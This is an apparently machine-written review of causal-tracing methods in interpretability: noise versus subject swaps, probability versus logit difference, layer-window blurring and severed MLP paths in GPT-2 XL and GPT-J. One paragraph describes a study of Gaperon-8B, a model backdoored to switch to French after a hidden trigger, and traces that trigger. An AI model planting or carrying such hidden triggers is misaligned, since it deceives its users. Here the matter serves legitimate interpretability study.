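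For individual prompts, we can also check the corruption by comparing the probability of the right answer with those of competing answers. In Arora's corrupted run, "Seattle" was about as likely as Toronto and Chicago, so the corruption had worked. If the right answer fell from 98% to 40% but stayed far ahead of every other city, the total effect would also be large, but the model would still have information about which landmark the sentence described.

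Researchers should compute the whole map at several noise levels, for example two, three and four standard deviations, and compare the peak's position and its height as a share of the total effect. A peak that stays in the same layers at all three levels is unlikely to be an accident of the chosen noise. If the peak moves, researchers should report the range of layers it covers instead of a single layer.

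## Does swapping the subject give the same map as adding noise?

Instead of adding noise, an experimenter can make the model lose a fact by swapping the subject, turning "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". In the corrupted run, the model processes an ordinary sentence with unaltered embeddings. If GPT-2 XL recalls facts in middle-layer MLP modules at the last subject token, we would expect both methods to show a peak there. Zhang and Nanda compared the two and found that the middle-layer peak almost vanished when they swapped subjects.

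### The comparison on 145 pairs of facts

Swapping the subject requires two prompts with the same number of tokens, so that each clean state has a matching position in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 such pairs with different answers from Meng and colleagues' prompts. They used each prompt in a pair once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL recalled these facts comparatively well, giving the right answer an average probability of 49.0%, compared with 27.0% in the original sample of 1,000 prompts.

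For the noise runs, they added the usual noise to the subject tokens of the same prompts. Under both corruptions, they restored the MLP outputs in a window of five adjacent layers at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, close to the peak at layer 17 in the original traces. The swap produced hardly any peak there. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under the swap. The contrast appeared whether they measured probability or logit difference, and noise also gave the more pronounced peak in the smaller GPT-2 Large.

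Under the swap, the map shows large effects in the first three layers, but Zhang and Nanda set these aside because the first MLP module in GPT-2 strongly influences the output in any task. The map lacks the middle-layer rise on which the claim about factual recall depends.

### What a swap leaves in place

Suppose one middle-layer MLP module, A, outputs the information that the Eiffel Tower is a famous European landmark, and another, B, outputs which city it is in. Adding noise to the subject disrupts both outputs. Swapping the subject for the Colosseum changes B's output but leaves A's much the same, because the Colosseum is also a famous European landmark.

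| Restored module (invented example) | After noise | After a swap to the Colosseum |
|---|---|---|
| A: "famous European landmark" | "Paris" and "Rome" both become more likely | Almost nothing changes |
| B: the city | "Paris" gains on every other city | "Paris" gains and "Rome" loses |

Tracing with noise finds states that help restore what the noise removed from the subject, while tracing with a swap finds only states that distinguish one subject from the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this limit with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that treat Merkel and Biden differently, but misses any component that recognises a political leader or prepares the model to name a country.

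If the middle layers write a lot of general information of this kind, the peak should be higher under noise even if both methods work perfectly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda also found a higher peak under noise when they measured the difference between logits. In the example, A raises the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" equally, so restoring it doesn't change that difference. General information could explain their result only if later modules depended on it, for instance if B could look up a city only after A had marked the subject as a landmark.

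The choice of replacement also matters. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Louvre would leave the answer "Paris" unchanged, so the trace would have nothing to restore. Swapping it for a river in Asia would change much more than swapping it for the Colosseum. One could therefore test whether shared information explains the missing peak by using replacements that are less and less like the original subject. If it does, the peak should grow, even though neither prompt contains noise.

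### The swapped prompt has an answer of its own

Noise leaves the model's probability spread across several cities, whereas a swap concentrates it on "Rome". After a swap, a restored state has to overcome that concentration before "Paris" can become likely, so the effect of restoring a state looks smaller when researchers measure it in probabilities.

The published averages allow a rough calculation. In the clean runs, the right answer's logit was on average 6.85 above that of the other prompt's answer. Because every pair ran in both directions, it must have been below by the same average after a swap. Suppose that noise gives "Paris" and "Rome" equal logits, that all other answers have negligible probability, and that restoring some window closes one third of the gap between the corrupted and clean logit differences under both noise and swapping.

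| Corruption | Lead of "Paris" in logits, before and after restoring | Probability of "Paris", before and after restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 → 2.28 | 50% → 91% |
| Swap | −6.85 → −2.28 | 0.1% → 9% |

The same proportional recovery adds 41 percentage points after noise and only 9 after the swap. Real noise runs spread their probability over many cities, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. The effect could account for part of the higher peak in probability, but it can't explain the contrast in logit difference, because Zhang and Nanda divided that measure by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

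### Does noise push the model off distribution?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms by putting it off distribution, so that its modules receive inputs unlike any they processed in training. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small on a task that involves no stored facts. The model should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task. Heads called name movers attend from the last token to one of the names and copy it, while S-inhibition heads reduce their attention to the repeated name.

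Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to it. In 500 clean sentences, the name-mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. The swap preserved this pattern but reversed the roles of the names. Under noise, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on the right name and 0.21 on the other.

This division is weak evidence that the mechanism is broken. If the second "John" is unreadable, the model has no information about which name the sentence repeats, so it is reasonable for its prediction to be split between the two.

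A restoration experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine where the name movers attend. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, this brought the logit difference to 1.04 after the swap but only 0.49 after noise. The name movers' attention returned almost to normal after the swap but not after noise, so the noise must still have been affecting them in some other way.

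Noise also disrupted a head in the first layer that, in clean sentences, helps with the task by detecting that a name occurs twice. Under noise, the head appeared to harm performance and largely stopped attending to the earlier occurrence. It reads the noised embedding directly, before any other module can process it.

However, when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, noise and swapping identified the same five heads by logit difference. In another task, GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found by the two methods as mostly disjoint, but three of the five heads that swapping identified by logit difference also appear in the list for noise.

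### How far this carries over to facts

The general concern also applies to factual prompts, since the usual noise leaves embeddings far longer than normal. But the indirect-object task adds noise to a single token and tests how attention heads compare names within a sentence, while the factual traces add noise to the whole subject and restore MLP outputs. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and report no comparable check of attention patterns or partial recovery for facts.

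Noise made restoration less successful than swapping did with repeated names, but gave a higher peak with facts. Abnormal inputs might cause both results, by blocking recovery in one circuit and exaggerating it in another, but the result with repeated names doesn't show that noise exaggerates recovery with facts.

Noise doesn't always inflate MLP peaks, as a test on arithmetic shows. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J two worked arithmetic problems and a third to complete, then corrupted the two numbers in the third with noise or replaced them with other numbers. They restored single MLP outputs at the last token of the prompt. For addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

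The two researchers say they are not calling the noise results illusory or inflated. They recommend swapping the subject wherever possible, because the corrupted prompt is then ordinary text, and accept noise where no suitable replacement of equal length exists. This is sensible advice for new experiments, but it doesn't establish which of the two maps of factual recall is more accurate.

### Probability makes the last subject token stand out

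The choice of measure also affects the other half of the original claim, that recall happens at the subject's last token. To test this, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every position of the factual prompts. They summed the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided the total by the corresponding total for its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio measured in probability | Ratio measured in logit difference |
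|---|---|---|
| Swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Under both corruptions, the last subject token looks much more important when the effect is measured in probability than in logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger effect than the last subject token. The original traces measured probability, so part of the concentration at the last subject token comes from the choice of metric.

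The reason is how a model converts logits into probabilities. Suppose, as before, that a swap leaves "Paris" 6.85 logits behind "Rome", and that these are the only possible answers. A state that restores 2 logits adds about 0.7 percentage points to the probability of "Paris", while one that restores 5 logits adds about 13.5. The second state's effect is 2.5 times as large in logits but 20 times as large in probability. Measuring effects in probability therefore exaggerates the strongest states and makes moderate ones nearly invisible, especially when the right answer starts far behind.

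Noise gives a more pronounced peak across the layers, but the ratios show the reverse across the subject tokens, where the swap concentrates more of the effect on the last token with either measure. The swap therefore weakens the evidence for the middle layers but supports the role of the last subject token better than noise does.

Another reason Zhang and Nanda generally advise against probability is that it can't fall below zero, so it may hide components that work against the right answer. In the indirect-object task, the swap reduced the right name's probability to 0.03 on average, which left little room for a harmful head to lower it further. They found both known harmful heads using logit difference but only one using probability.

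Logit difference compares the right answer with a wrong one, and adding noise doesn't supply a wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda used the correct answer to the swapped prompt. Lu and colleagues used the false object that CounterFact lists for each fact, such as "Milan" for a state road in Virginia. A noised prompt may not point to either answer, so the result depends partly on which wrong answer the researcher chooses.

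### Replacing the subject with a constant

Noise and swaps can both lower performance for reasons other than missing information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information the model needs, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. For example, a swap makes the model treat the Eiffel Tower as the Colosseum. Noise can produce a combination of signals that the model never had to handle in training. Neither method fully removes the original information, since noise leaves traces of the name and researchers choose a swap's replacement to resemble the original.

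Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a constant that carries no information about which subject the prompt contained. They trained the constant on 60% of their factual prompts and tested it on the rest with GPT-2 XL. On the test prompts, the probability of the right answer was 30.6% in clean runs, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.

In this comparison, the constant gave a sharper map than noise did. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention outputs in layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2%. Around layers 15 to 23, where attention at that token seems to matter little, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

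The method favours high peaks to some extent, because Li and Janson trained the constant to make restoring the chosen component as successful as possible. That training doesn't explain the lower values in layers 15 to 23, so they are better evidence of a sharper map than the peaks are. These results concern attention at the late site, so they don't settle the dispute over MLP modules at the last subject token.

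### Comparisons on newer models

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, made the same measurements with two kinds of corruption on the same prompts. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Gaperon-8B, switches from English to French after a hidden trigger of nine Latin tokens. They replaced the trigger's embeddings with either noise or the embeddings of common English words, then restored the clean state at the prompt's last token, where the trigger ends.

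At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two corruptions gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other. But at layer 3, restoration recovered 1% of the switch to French when the trigger was corrupted with noise and 47% when it was replaced with ordinary words. The researchers explain that noise leaves the other trigger tokens so damaged that the next few layers can't combine them with the restored state. Noise also made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other degenerate text in 6 of 10 test cases.

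Their paper warns that noise inflates estimates of recovery in early layers, but the layer 3 figures show the opposite. Those figures do fit the concern that, in factual traces, noise on the rest of the name makes the early site appear to begin later than it does. However, common English words differ from a swapped-in subject because they don't point the model towards a rival answer.

Work on images gives another result that conflicts with the one from GPT-2 XL. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) studied BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. Replacing a picture with one that differed in a single respect, such as a goat instead of a puppy, revealed effects in middle-layer MLP modules, while adding noise revealed effects only in the last layer. They consider the map from swapping pictures more reliable, partly because earlier studies, including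 one by Meng and colleagues, had found middle layers important. That argument is partly circular, because Meng and colleagues used noise to locate those layers. Golovanevsky and colleagues also cite Zhang and Nanda as showing that noise can give illusory results, but Zhang and Nanda only call this conceivable.

Researchers have swapped factual prompts in newer models, but not always at a useful resolution. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes patches between paired CounterFact prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, in blocks of eight layers. It reports that most patches left the answer unchanged, while those at certain combinations of token and layer always changed it. The effects are therefore concentrated, but blocks of eight layers are too coarse to test for a peak around a single layer.

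Studies that trace with noise alone still find the familiar pattern. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, found strong effects at the subject tokens in a Llama 2 model, especially in middle-layer MLP modules. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports an early MLP site at the last subject token in all four of its models. Two further tests in that paper, a gradient-based attribution and an experiment that disables MLP modules, support this location. Neither test restores clean states in a noised run, so their agreement is better evidence for the site than another noise trace would be. The two studies did not repeat their traces with swapped subjects, so they don't show whether the middle-layer peak shrinks in these models as it did in GPT-2 XL.

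## Why are several layers restored at once, and how does that change the map?

Restoring a single module's output in GPT-2 XL had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues inferred that the decisive information accumulates over several layers. They therefore restored the outputs of ten adjacent layers at one token, from layer *l* − 4 to layer *l* + 5, and plotted the result at layer *l*. The window contains fewer layers when *l* is close to the first or last layer.

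Researchers still use this window. For example, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* restores ten layers for the same reason. The map has one value for every layer, but each value measures the effect of restoring up to ten layers together, so its peaks need careful interpretation.

### How a single layer becomes a plateau

Suppose that each layer *k* has its own effect *e* on the answer and that these effects simply add up. The value plotted at layer *l* is then

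$$W_l = \sum_{k=l-4}^{l+5} e_k$$

Layer *k* falls inside every window plotted from layer *k* − 5 to layer *k* + 4, so if it is the only layer that matters, the map has a plateau ten layers wide. Very different models can also produce the same value at the same layer. For example, in each of five invented cases for a 48-layer model, the map reaches 6 percentage points at layer 17.

| What the MLP layers do (invented) | What the ten-layer map looks like |
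|---|---|
| Layer 17 alone adds 6 points | Flat at 6 from layer 12 to layer 21, zero elsewhere |
| Layers 13 and 21 add 3 points each | 3 at layers 8 to 15, 6 at layers 16 and 17, 3 at layers 18 to 25 |
| Layers 13 to 22 add 0.6 points each | A triangle that starts at layer 8, peaks at layer 17 and ends at layer 26 |
| Layers 13 and 22 add 6 points, but only together | A spike of 6 at layer 17, zero elsewhere |
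| All 48 layers add 0.6 points each | Flat at 6 from layer 4 to layer 42, lower at both ends |

In the second case, the map peaks at layers 16 and 17, which contribute nothing, because the window covers both layer 13 and layer 21 only at those positions. In the fourth case, the map spikes at one layer because two distant layers have to be clean at the same time and only one window contains both. A peak narrower than the window therefore points to layers that depend on one another, or to the end of the model, rather than to a single important layer.

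The plateau also appears in real data. Zhang and Nanda restored five layers at a time, so the large effects they attributed to the first MLP module appeared at the first three plotted layers. A five-layer window reaches two layers to either side of its centre, so the windows centred at layers 0, 1 and 2 all include layer 0.

Because restoring several layers at once spreads one layer's effect over its neighbours, a test for concentrated facts can give wrong results. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J with five-layer windows and looked for facts that the model seemed to recall in just a few layers. They counted a fact as concentrated if at most three layers besides the top one reached half of the top effect, and 74 facts passed. But if a single MLP layer produced the whole effect and effects were additive, its four nearest neighbours would show the same effect and the fact would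 fail, unless the layer was among the first two or last two in the model. Many of the 74 facts may therefore need several layers together, while some of the other 578 may depend on just one.

Averaging over prompts blurs the map further. If half the facts depended only on layer 13 and the other half only on layer 21, the average map would have the same shape as the second row of the table. A smooth peak in the average map can therefore come from a band of layers that every fact depends on, or from single layers that differ from fact to fact.

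Neighbouring values do contain some finer information. Moving the window up by one layer adds a layer at the top and drops one at the bottom:

$$W_{l+1} - W_l = e_{l+6} - e_{l-4}$$

For example, if effects were additive, a sharp rise between layers 11 and 12 would suggest that layer 17 matters, because layer 17 enters the window at that step. This inference fails in GPT-2 XL, where the measured effects are not additive.

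### The ends of the map

In the model described by the fifth row of the table, no layer matters more than any other, but the plotted effect still varies because windows near either end contain fewer layers. With layers numbered from 0 to 47, the window plotted at layer 0 contains only six layers and the one at layer 47 only five. The plotted effect would rise from 3.6 points at layer 0 to 6 at layer 4, stay there until layer 42 and fall to 3 at layer 47. A reader could mistake this plateau for evidence that the middle layers matter most.

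Hase and colleagues observed this edge effect in GPT-J. For each fact, they recorded the layer with the highest traced effect, then compared these peaks across window sizes. With ten-layer windows, many peaks clumped at layer 5, counting from 1. As the window shrank, that clump moved towards layer 1, and a similar clump at layer 24 moved towards layer 28. Peaks clump at layer 5 because the window plotted there contains all of the first few layers plus some later ones, and so usually has a larger effect than the shorter windows plotted at layers 1 to 4. A fact that depends on the model's first layer can therefore peak at layer 5.

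A group of ten layers has no middle layer, which causes another small distortion. The paper by Meng and colleagues places the extra layer above the plotted one, so a peak at layer 17 means layers 13 to 22. Arora's code places it below and restores layers *l* − 5 to *l* + 4, so the same peak means layers 12 to 21. Hase and colleagues describe windows that cover layers 1 to 5 when plotted at layer 1 and layers 1 to 10 when plotted at layer 5, which together fit neither rule. A shift of one layer hardly matters for a peak this blurred, but it matters to anyone who copies a layer number from one study into another.

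*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models that process both images and text read values from bar charts, avoids both problems. It uses only windows that fit entirely inside the model and plots each one at its true midpoint, expressed as a share of the model's depth. For a window of *w* layers that starts at layer *s* in a model with *L* layers, the position is

$$d = \frac{s + (w-1)/2}{L-1}$$

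A four-layer window that starts at layer 10 of a 28-layer model has its midpoint at 11.5, or 43% of the way through. Every plotted value covers the same number of layers, and plotting each window at its midpoint means readers don't have to guess whether more of its layers fall on one side of the point.

### Ten layers in deep and shallow models

Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, but a much larger share of a shallower model. The last two columns of the table below show how much this reduces the map's resolution.

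| Layers in the model | Share covered by ten layers | Number of complete windows | Layers present in every complete window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 21% | 39 | None |
| 28 | 36% | 19 | None |
| 16 | 63% | 7 | 6 to 9 |

In a 16-layer model, every complete ten-layer window includes layers 6 to 9. If restoring just one of these four layers accounted for all the recovery, all seven complete windows would show the same effect, and the map could not distinguish this model from one in which every layer contributed equally. In a 48-layer model, a ten-layer window could at least distinguish an effect in the first third of the layers from one in the last third.

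A fixed window can also make similar models look different. If two models recall facts over the same share of their depth, the peak will look broader in the shallower one, because the window blurs it over a larger share of the layers. Scaling the window with depth reduces this problem. Hase and colleagues used a window of five of GPT-J's 28 layers (18%) for most of their work on that model, and ten layers for GPT-2 XL. Depth isn't the only consideration, though, since LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, needs a different window size from the language model LLaMA.

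The blur also affects comparisons between methods. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared its traces of two diffusion models with a gradient-based measure, after summing that measure over the same ten-layer windows. The rank correlations across layers were 0.90 and 0.98. The paper also set MLP outputs to zero in ten-layer windows, and the resulting damage correlated with the traces at 0.95 and 0.98. These correlations are good evidence that the methods produce the same broad peak. They are weaker evidence about particular layers, because a model with around 30 layers has room for only three windows that don't overlap, and smoothing makes any two single-peaked curves more alike.

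### Joint effects compared with summed effects

If effects were additive, the effect of restoring a window of layers would equal the sum of the small effects of restoring each layer alone. Zhang and Nanda tested this at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, using noise as the corruption and probability as the measure. They restored each MLP output on its own, then summed the single-layer effects inside each window. With a five-layer window, the value for layer 4 was the sum of the effects for layers 2 to 6. They compared the highest sum in the middle layers with the highest effect from restoring a whole window at once.

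| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by summed peak | Summed peak as a share of the joint peak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 | 71% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 57% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 63% |

The last column is the inverse of the one before it. Restoring layers together recovers considerably more than the sum of their separate effects, but that sum is still more than half of each joint peak. The windows therefore enlarge an existing effect. That effect is weak, however. The peak at layer 15 was low in the single-layer traces, and Zhang and Nanda found a weak middle-layer peak or none at all across both measures and both types of corruption.

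The excess over the sum is largest with a window of five layers, so it does not grow steadily with window size. The ratio compares two maxima, which may occur at different layers. Zhang and Nanda found similar results in their other comparisons, with the joint peak typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak.

The sum of single-layer effects is an imperfect baseline because it can count the same recovered information several times. When only layer 13's MLP output is clean, later MLPs recompute their outputs and may build on what they receive, so layer 13's measured effect can include some of their contribution. In the extreme case, where any one of ten layers could restore the answer alone, the sum would be ten times the joint effect. A ratio of joint effect to sum above 1 therefore means that interactions that make the layers more effective together outweigh any double counting.

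### What happens inside the window

Zhang and Nanda offer two explanations for the excess, both as speculation. One is that the window blocks corrupted information. If only layer 13 is restored, the MLP modules in layers 14 to 22 still receive a mostly noisy state, and their outputs may weaken the effect of that restoration. Restoring all ten layers overwrites those outputs with clean ones. The other is that the layers together do something none can do alone, such as raising the right answer's logit by a large amount.

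Two invented modules, A and B, show how each explanation leads to a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. In the blocking example, the clean outputs of A and B each add 1 unit of support for "Seattle", but B cancels 0.6 of A's unit whenever B computes from a noised state. In the threshold example, A and B each add 1 to a signal *x*, which is 1.5 in the corrupted run. A later module outputs max(0, *x* − 2), the part of the signal above 2.

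| Invented example | A restored | B restored | Sum of the two | Both restored together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Threshold | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 |

The joint effect is 1.4 times the sum in the blocking example and 1.5 times in the threshold example, so we can't identify the mechanism from the ratio alone. With blocking, each module supplies useful information and the single-layer trace underestimates A, whereas with a threshold, the size of either module's effect depends on how much of the signal is already there.

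One could distinguish them by restoring A while holding B's output at its value from the corrupted run. A's effect would rise from 0.4 to 1 in the blocking example and stay at 0.5 in the threshold example. Zhang and Nanda don't report such a test.

The excess probably also comes partly from measuring effects as changes in probability. When the probability is low, each equal increase in the logit raises it by more than the last. In the original GPT-2 XL traces, restoring the best fixed MLP window raised the answer's mean probability from 8.47% to 15.0%. Suppose that ten layers contribute equally to that rise and that their effects on the logit add up exactly. Each layer alone would then raise the probability by about 0.51 percentage points, for a sum of 5.1, whereas all ten together raise it by 6.5. The joint effect is about 1.27 times the sum, even though the layers don't interact.

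This is a rough estimate, because it treats an average over very different prompts as if it were one prompt. It suggests that the conversion to probabilities explains some of the 1.59 that Zhang and Nanda measured for ten layers. The conversion can't be the whole explanation, since they also compared joint and summed effects using logit differences.

### What a peak in a windowed map supports

For GPT-2 XL, the MLP peak at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together, so it is evidence about that whole band and doesn't show that layer 17 holds the fact, or even contributes. The windows plotted at layers 16 and 18 each share nine of their ten layers with the window at 17, so a small change in the sample of prompts could easily move the peak.

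A trace that restores ten layers at once doesn't show that all ten take part, because one decisive layer would also produce high values at ten neighbouring positions. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome* correctly warns that such a trace does not point to one layer that contains all the knowledge. It then adds that the knowledge is spread over several consecutive MLP modules, which the trace can't establish either. Small single-layer effects are better evidence for a spread. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* is suitably cautious when a wider window has a larger effect. It concludes only that recovery has built up across the window, not that all the layers do the same job.

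Hase and colleagues found that traced effects in GPT-J grew with the number of restored layers. We should expect this whenever most layers help at least a little, since a ten-layer window contains a five-layer window plus five more layers. A larger effect from a wider window therefore doesn't show that the wider window is the right one.

### Why residual states don't need a window

Meng and colleagues did not need to restore several layers at once for residual states, because each state already sums everything that earlier layers have added at its token. The result of restoring one state therefore corresponds to a single token and layer on the map.

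The drawback is that the model may write the information in an earlier or later layer than this cell's. Once the state of "le" after layer 15 is clean, the MLP modules from layer 16 onwards receive that clean state as input and can produce nearly clean outputs. If a module in layer 20 supplied the city's name, restoring the state at layer 15 could still bring back "Seattle", provided that the state identified the tower. The effect of restoring states could therefore peak at layer 15 even if the important MLP outputs were anywhere in layers 13 to 22.

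Researchers can also restore states over a window. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* replaces the states of selected tokens in two or four adjacent layers. At each token, the last restored state overwrites the result of the earlier ones, so the earlier restorations can matter only through other tokens that attend to the restored token in the layers between. A four-layer window of states therefore doesn't combine four separate contributions the way a four-layer window of MLP outputs does.

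### Choosing and reporting a window

Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), a study of models that solve multi-step problems without writing out the steps, follows this order. Restoring individual layers had only marginal effects, but the important cells seemed to form rectangles on the map, so the researchers restored two-by-two blocks of cells. Most of the block sizes they tried preserved the same general flow of information, but they kept to two by two because larger blocks might inflate the result.

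They also judged that this size "best captures the information flow", but someone who expects a peak in the middle layers may prefer the window that shows it most clearly. Publishing the single-layer map next to maps for several window sizes, such as three, five and ten layers, lets readers judge for themselves. If a peak stays in the same layers as the window grows, its location is fairly secure. If it appears only with ten layers, the layers may depend on one another, or the window may have merged separate effects. Plotting the summed single-layer effects on the same axes would show how much of the peak's height comes from restoring the layers together.

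A peak is easier to interpret when the report gives the restored range, such as "layers 13 to 22", instead of a single layer number. The report should also state the model's depth and either omit incomplete windows or mark them. If a later analysis relies on the trace, the researcher can repeat that analysis with a second window size. Hase and colleagues did this when they compared traced effects with how well edits worked, and their results were nearly identical for windows of five and ten layers.

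To find which layers in a band matter, an experimenter could restore nine of the ten outputs, leaving out a different layer each time. If omitting layer 17 removed most of the effect while omitting any other layer changed little, the effect would depend mostly on layer 17. If each omission removed about a tenth of the effect, the contribution would be spread across the band. For GPT-2 XL, this would take ten more runs per prompt and noise draw, far fewer than the hundreds needed for the full map.

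## What does severing the MLP or attention path add?

Restoring the state of "le" after layer 15 can bring back "Seattle" whether that state already contains the city or MLP modules at "le" compute it in later layers. Attention at "le" could also contribute. An ordinary trace measures only the combined effect of these routes.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, an early version of their paper on GPT-2 XL, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a third intervention to separate the MLP and attention paths. As well as adding noise to the subject and restoring a state, they severed the MLP modules at the last subject token by holding the modules' outputs at their values from the corrupted run.

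### How a severed run works

The experimenter first processes the noised prompt and saves the output of every MLP module at the last subject token. The experimenter then repeats the run with the same noise, restores that token's clean residual state after layer *l*, and overwrites every later MLP output at the token with its saved value. After some later layer *n*, the token's state is

$$h^{(n)} = h_{\text{clean}}^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{n}\left(a^{(k)} + m_{\text{corrupted}}^{(k)}\right)$$

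The model still computes the attention contributions *a*, so these can change in response to the restored state, but the MLP contributions *m* can't. The MLP modules up to layer *l* don't need severing because they run before the restoration, so their outputs are corrupted anyway. To sever attention instead, the experimenter holds *a* at its corrupted values and lets the model compute *m*.

The tokens after the subject keep all their modules. If the experimenter also severed attention there, no information could travel from "le" to "downtown", and every restoration would fail.

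The result is the difference between a state's ordinary effect and its effect when the modules are severed. A large difference means that the state acted mainly through those modules.

### An example with three layers

In an invented three-layer model, attention in layer 1 assembles the name at the last subject token. The MLP modules in layers 2 and 3 each use the name to add 0.3 to the final probability of "Seattle", while the MLP module in layer 1 adds nothing. Attention at the end of the prompt reads the result after layer 3. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.7 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run.

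| State restored after | What the state contains | Ordinary effect | Effect with MLPs severed | Effect with attention severed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | The name | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2 | The name and half the support for "Seattle" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Layer 3 | The name and all the support for "Seattle" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The ordinary trace shows 0.6 at every layer. It would look the same if layer 1 had already produced the city, or if attention in layers 2 and 3 had produced it instead of the MLP modules. In the first case, we would expect no drop in either severed column. In the second, the two severed columns would swap values.

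The gap after a given layer measures the contribution of all the severed modules above it. It is largest after layer 1, even though that layer's own MLP module contributes nothing. The modules that matter are in the layers where the gap falls. It drops by 0.3 at layer 2 and by another 0.3 at layer 3.

### Severing as a path-specific effect

Pearl defined path-specific effects for questions of this kind. Instead of fixing a variable at one value for the whole system, he switches off selected connections. Each variable is a function of its inputs. Inputs on the chosen routes *g* take the values they have under treatment, and the other inputs keep the values they would have had without it:

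$$f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\left(pa_i(g),\; pa_i^*(\bar{g}),\; u\right)$$

Here *pa* stands for a variable's inputs, the asterisk marks their values without treatment, and *u* stands for background conditions such as the prompt and the noise. In a severed trace, the treatment is restoration. The later MLP modules at "le" behave as if no restoration had happened, while the rest of the model responds to it. Sharma and colleagues adapted this test to Mamba, which has no separate MLP and attention modules.

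Write *x* for the clean state at the restored layer, *x\** for the corrupted one, *Z* for the later MLP outputs at that token and *Y* for the answer's probability. Then

$$\text{severed effect} = E\left(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}\right) - E\left(Y_{x^*}\right) \qquad \text{gap} = E\left(Y_x\right) - E\left(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}\right)$$

The gap is therefore the loss from returning the MLP outputs to their corrupted values while the state stays clean. An experimenter could also keep the state corrupted and insert the MLP outputs from the restored run. The two measurements can disagree if either route alone is enough to produce the answer or if both are needed, just as restoring and damaging a component can give different results.

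Routes can also have opposite effects. Pearl mentions a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis but also reduces it by preventing pregnancies. Switching off the route through pregnancy would make the pill look more harmful. Similarly, severing modules that lower the probability of the right answer would raise the effect of a restored state. The curve could also stay unchanged because the effects of helpful and harmful modules cancel out.

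### The crossover in GPT-2 XL

When Meng and colleagues severed the MLP modules in GPT-2 XL, states in the lowest layers lost their effect on the answer, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. They conclude that the lower states are inputs to a decisive MLP computation and the higher states contain its output. They saw no such transition between lower and higher layers when they severed attention. They plot the comparison but don't give numbers for the severed effects.

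This crossover is better evidence for computation in the middle MLP modules than the height of the MLP peak is. The peak comes from restoring clean MLP outputs, which may only repeat information that an earlier module had already computed. In the severed run, restoring a clean state in a low layer recovers little of the answer unless the later MLP modules can respond to it, even though attention works everywhere. The effect of restoring a state in a higher layer no longer depends on those modules, so some computation that the answer depends on must happen between the two layers.

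The comparison also avoids some of the problems with the peak. It uses states restored one at a time, so no ten-layer window blurs the result. Both curves come from the same prompts, noise and measure. These choices still affect the difference between the curves, but less than they affect the height of either one.

The crossover happens gradually over a band of layers. Meng and colleagues used it, together with the MLP peak, to choose layer 18 for their fact-editing experiment. They describe this layer as roughly where MLP outputs switch from acting as lookup keys to acting as the values the lookup returns.

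They also plotted the comparison for individual prompts. Some fit the average pattern, but in a prompt about the location of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive states were at "Mitsubishi" and not at "Electric". Severing a path only at the last subject token would miss the computation here.

### How severed traces guided mass editing

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used severed traces to decide where to write new facts. Their method, MEMIT, changes thousands of facts at once by adjusting the weights of several MLP modules. They traced 501 facts in GPT-J, with ten noise draws each, and compared the effects at the last subject token with and without severing MLP modules or attention.

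Severing MLP modules produced a large gap, which shrank after layer 8. The researchers chose to edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, whereas the earlier method had edited only layer 5. For the larger GPT-NeoX, they chose layers 6 to 10.

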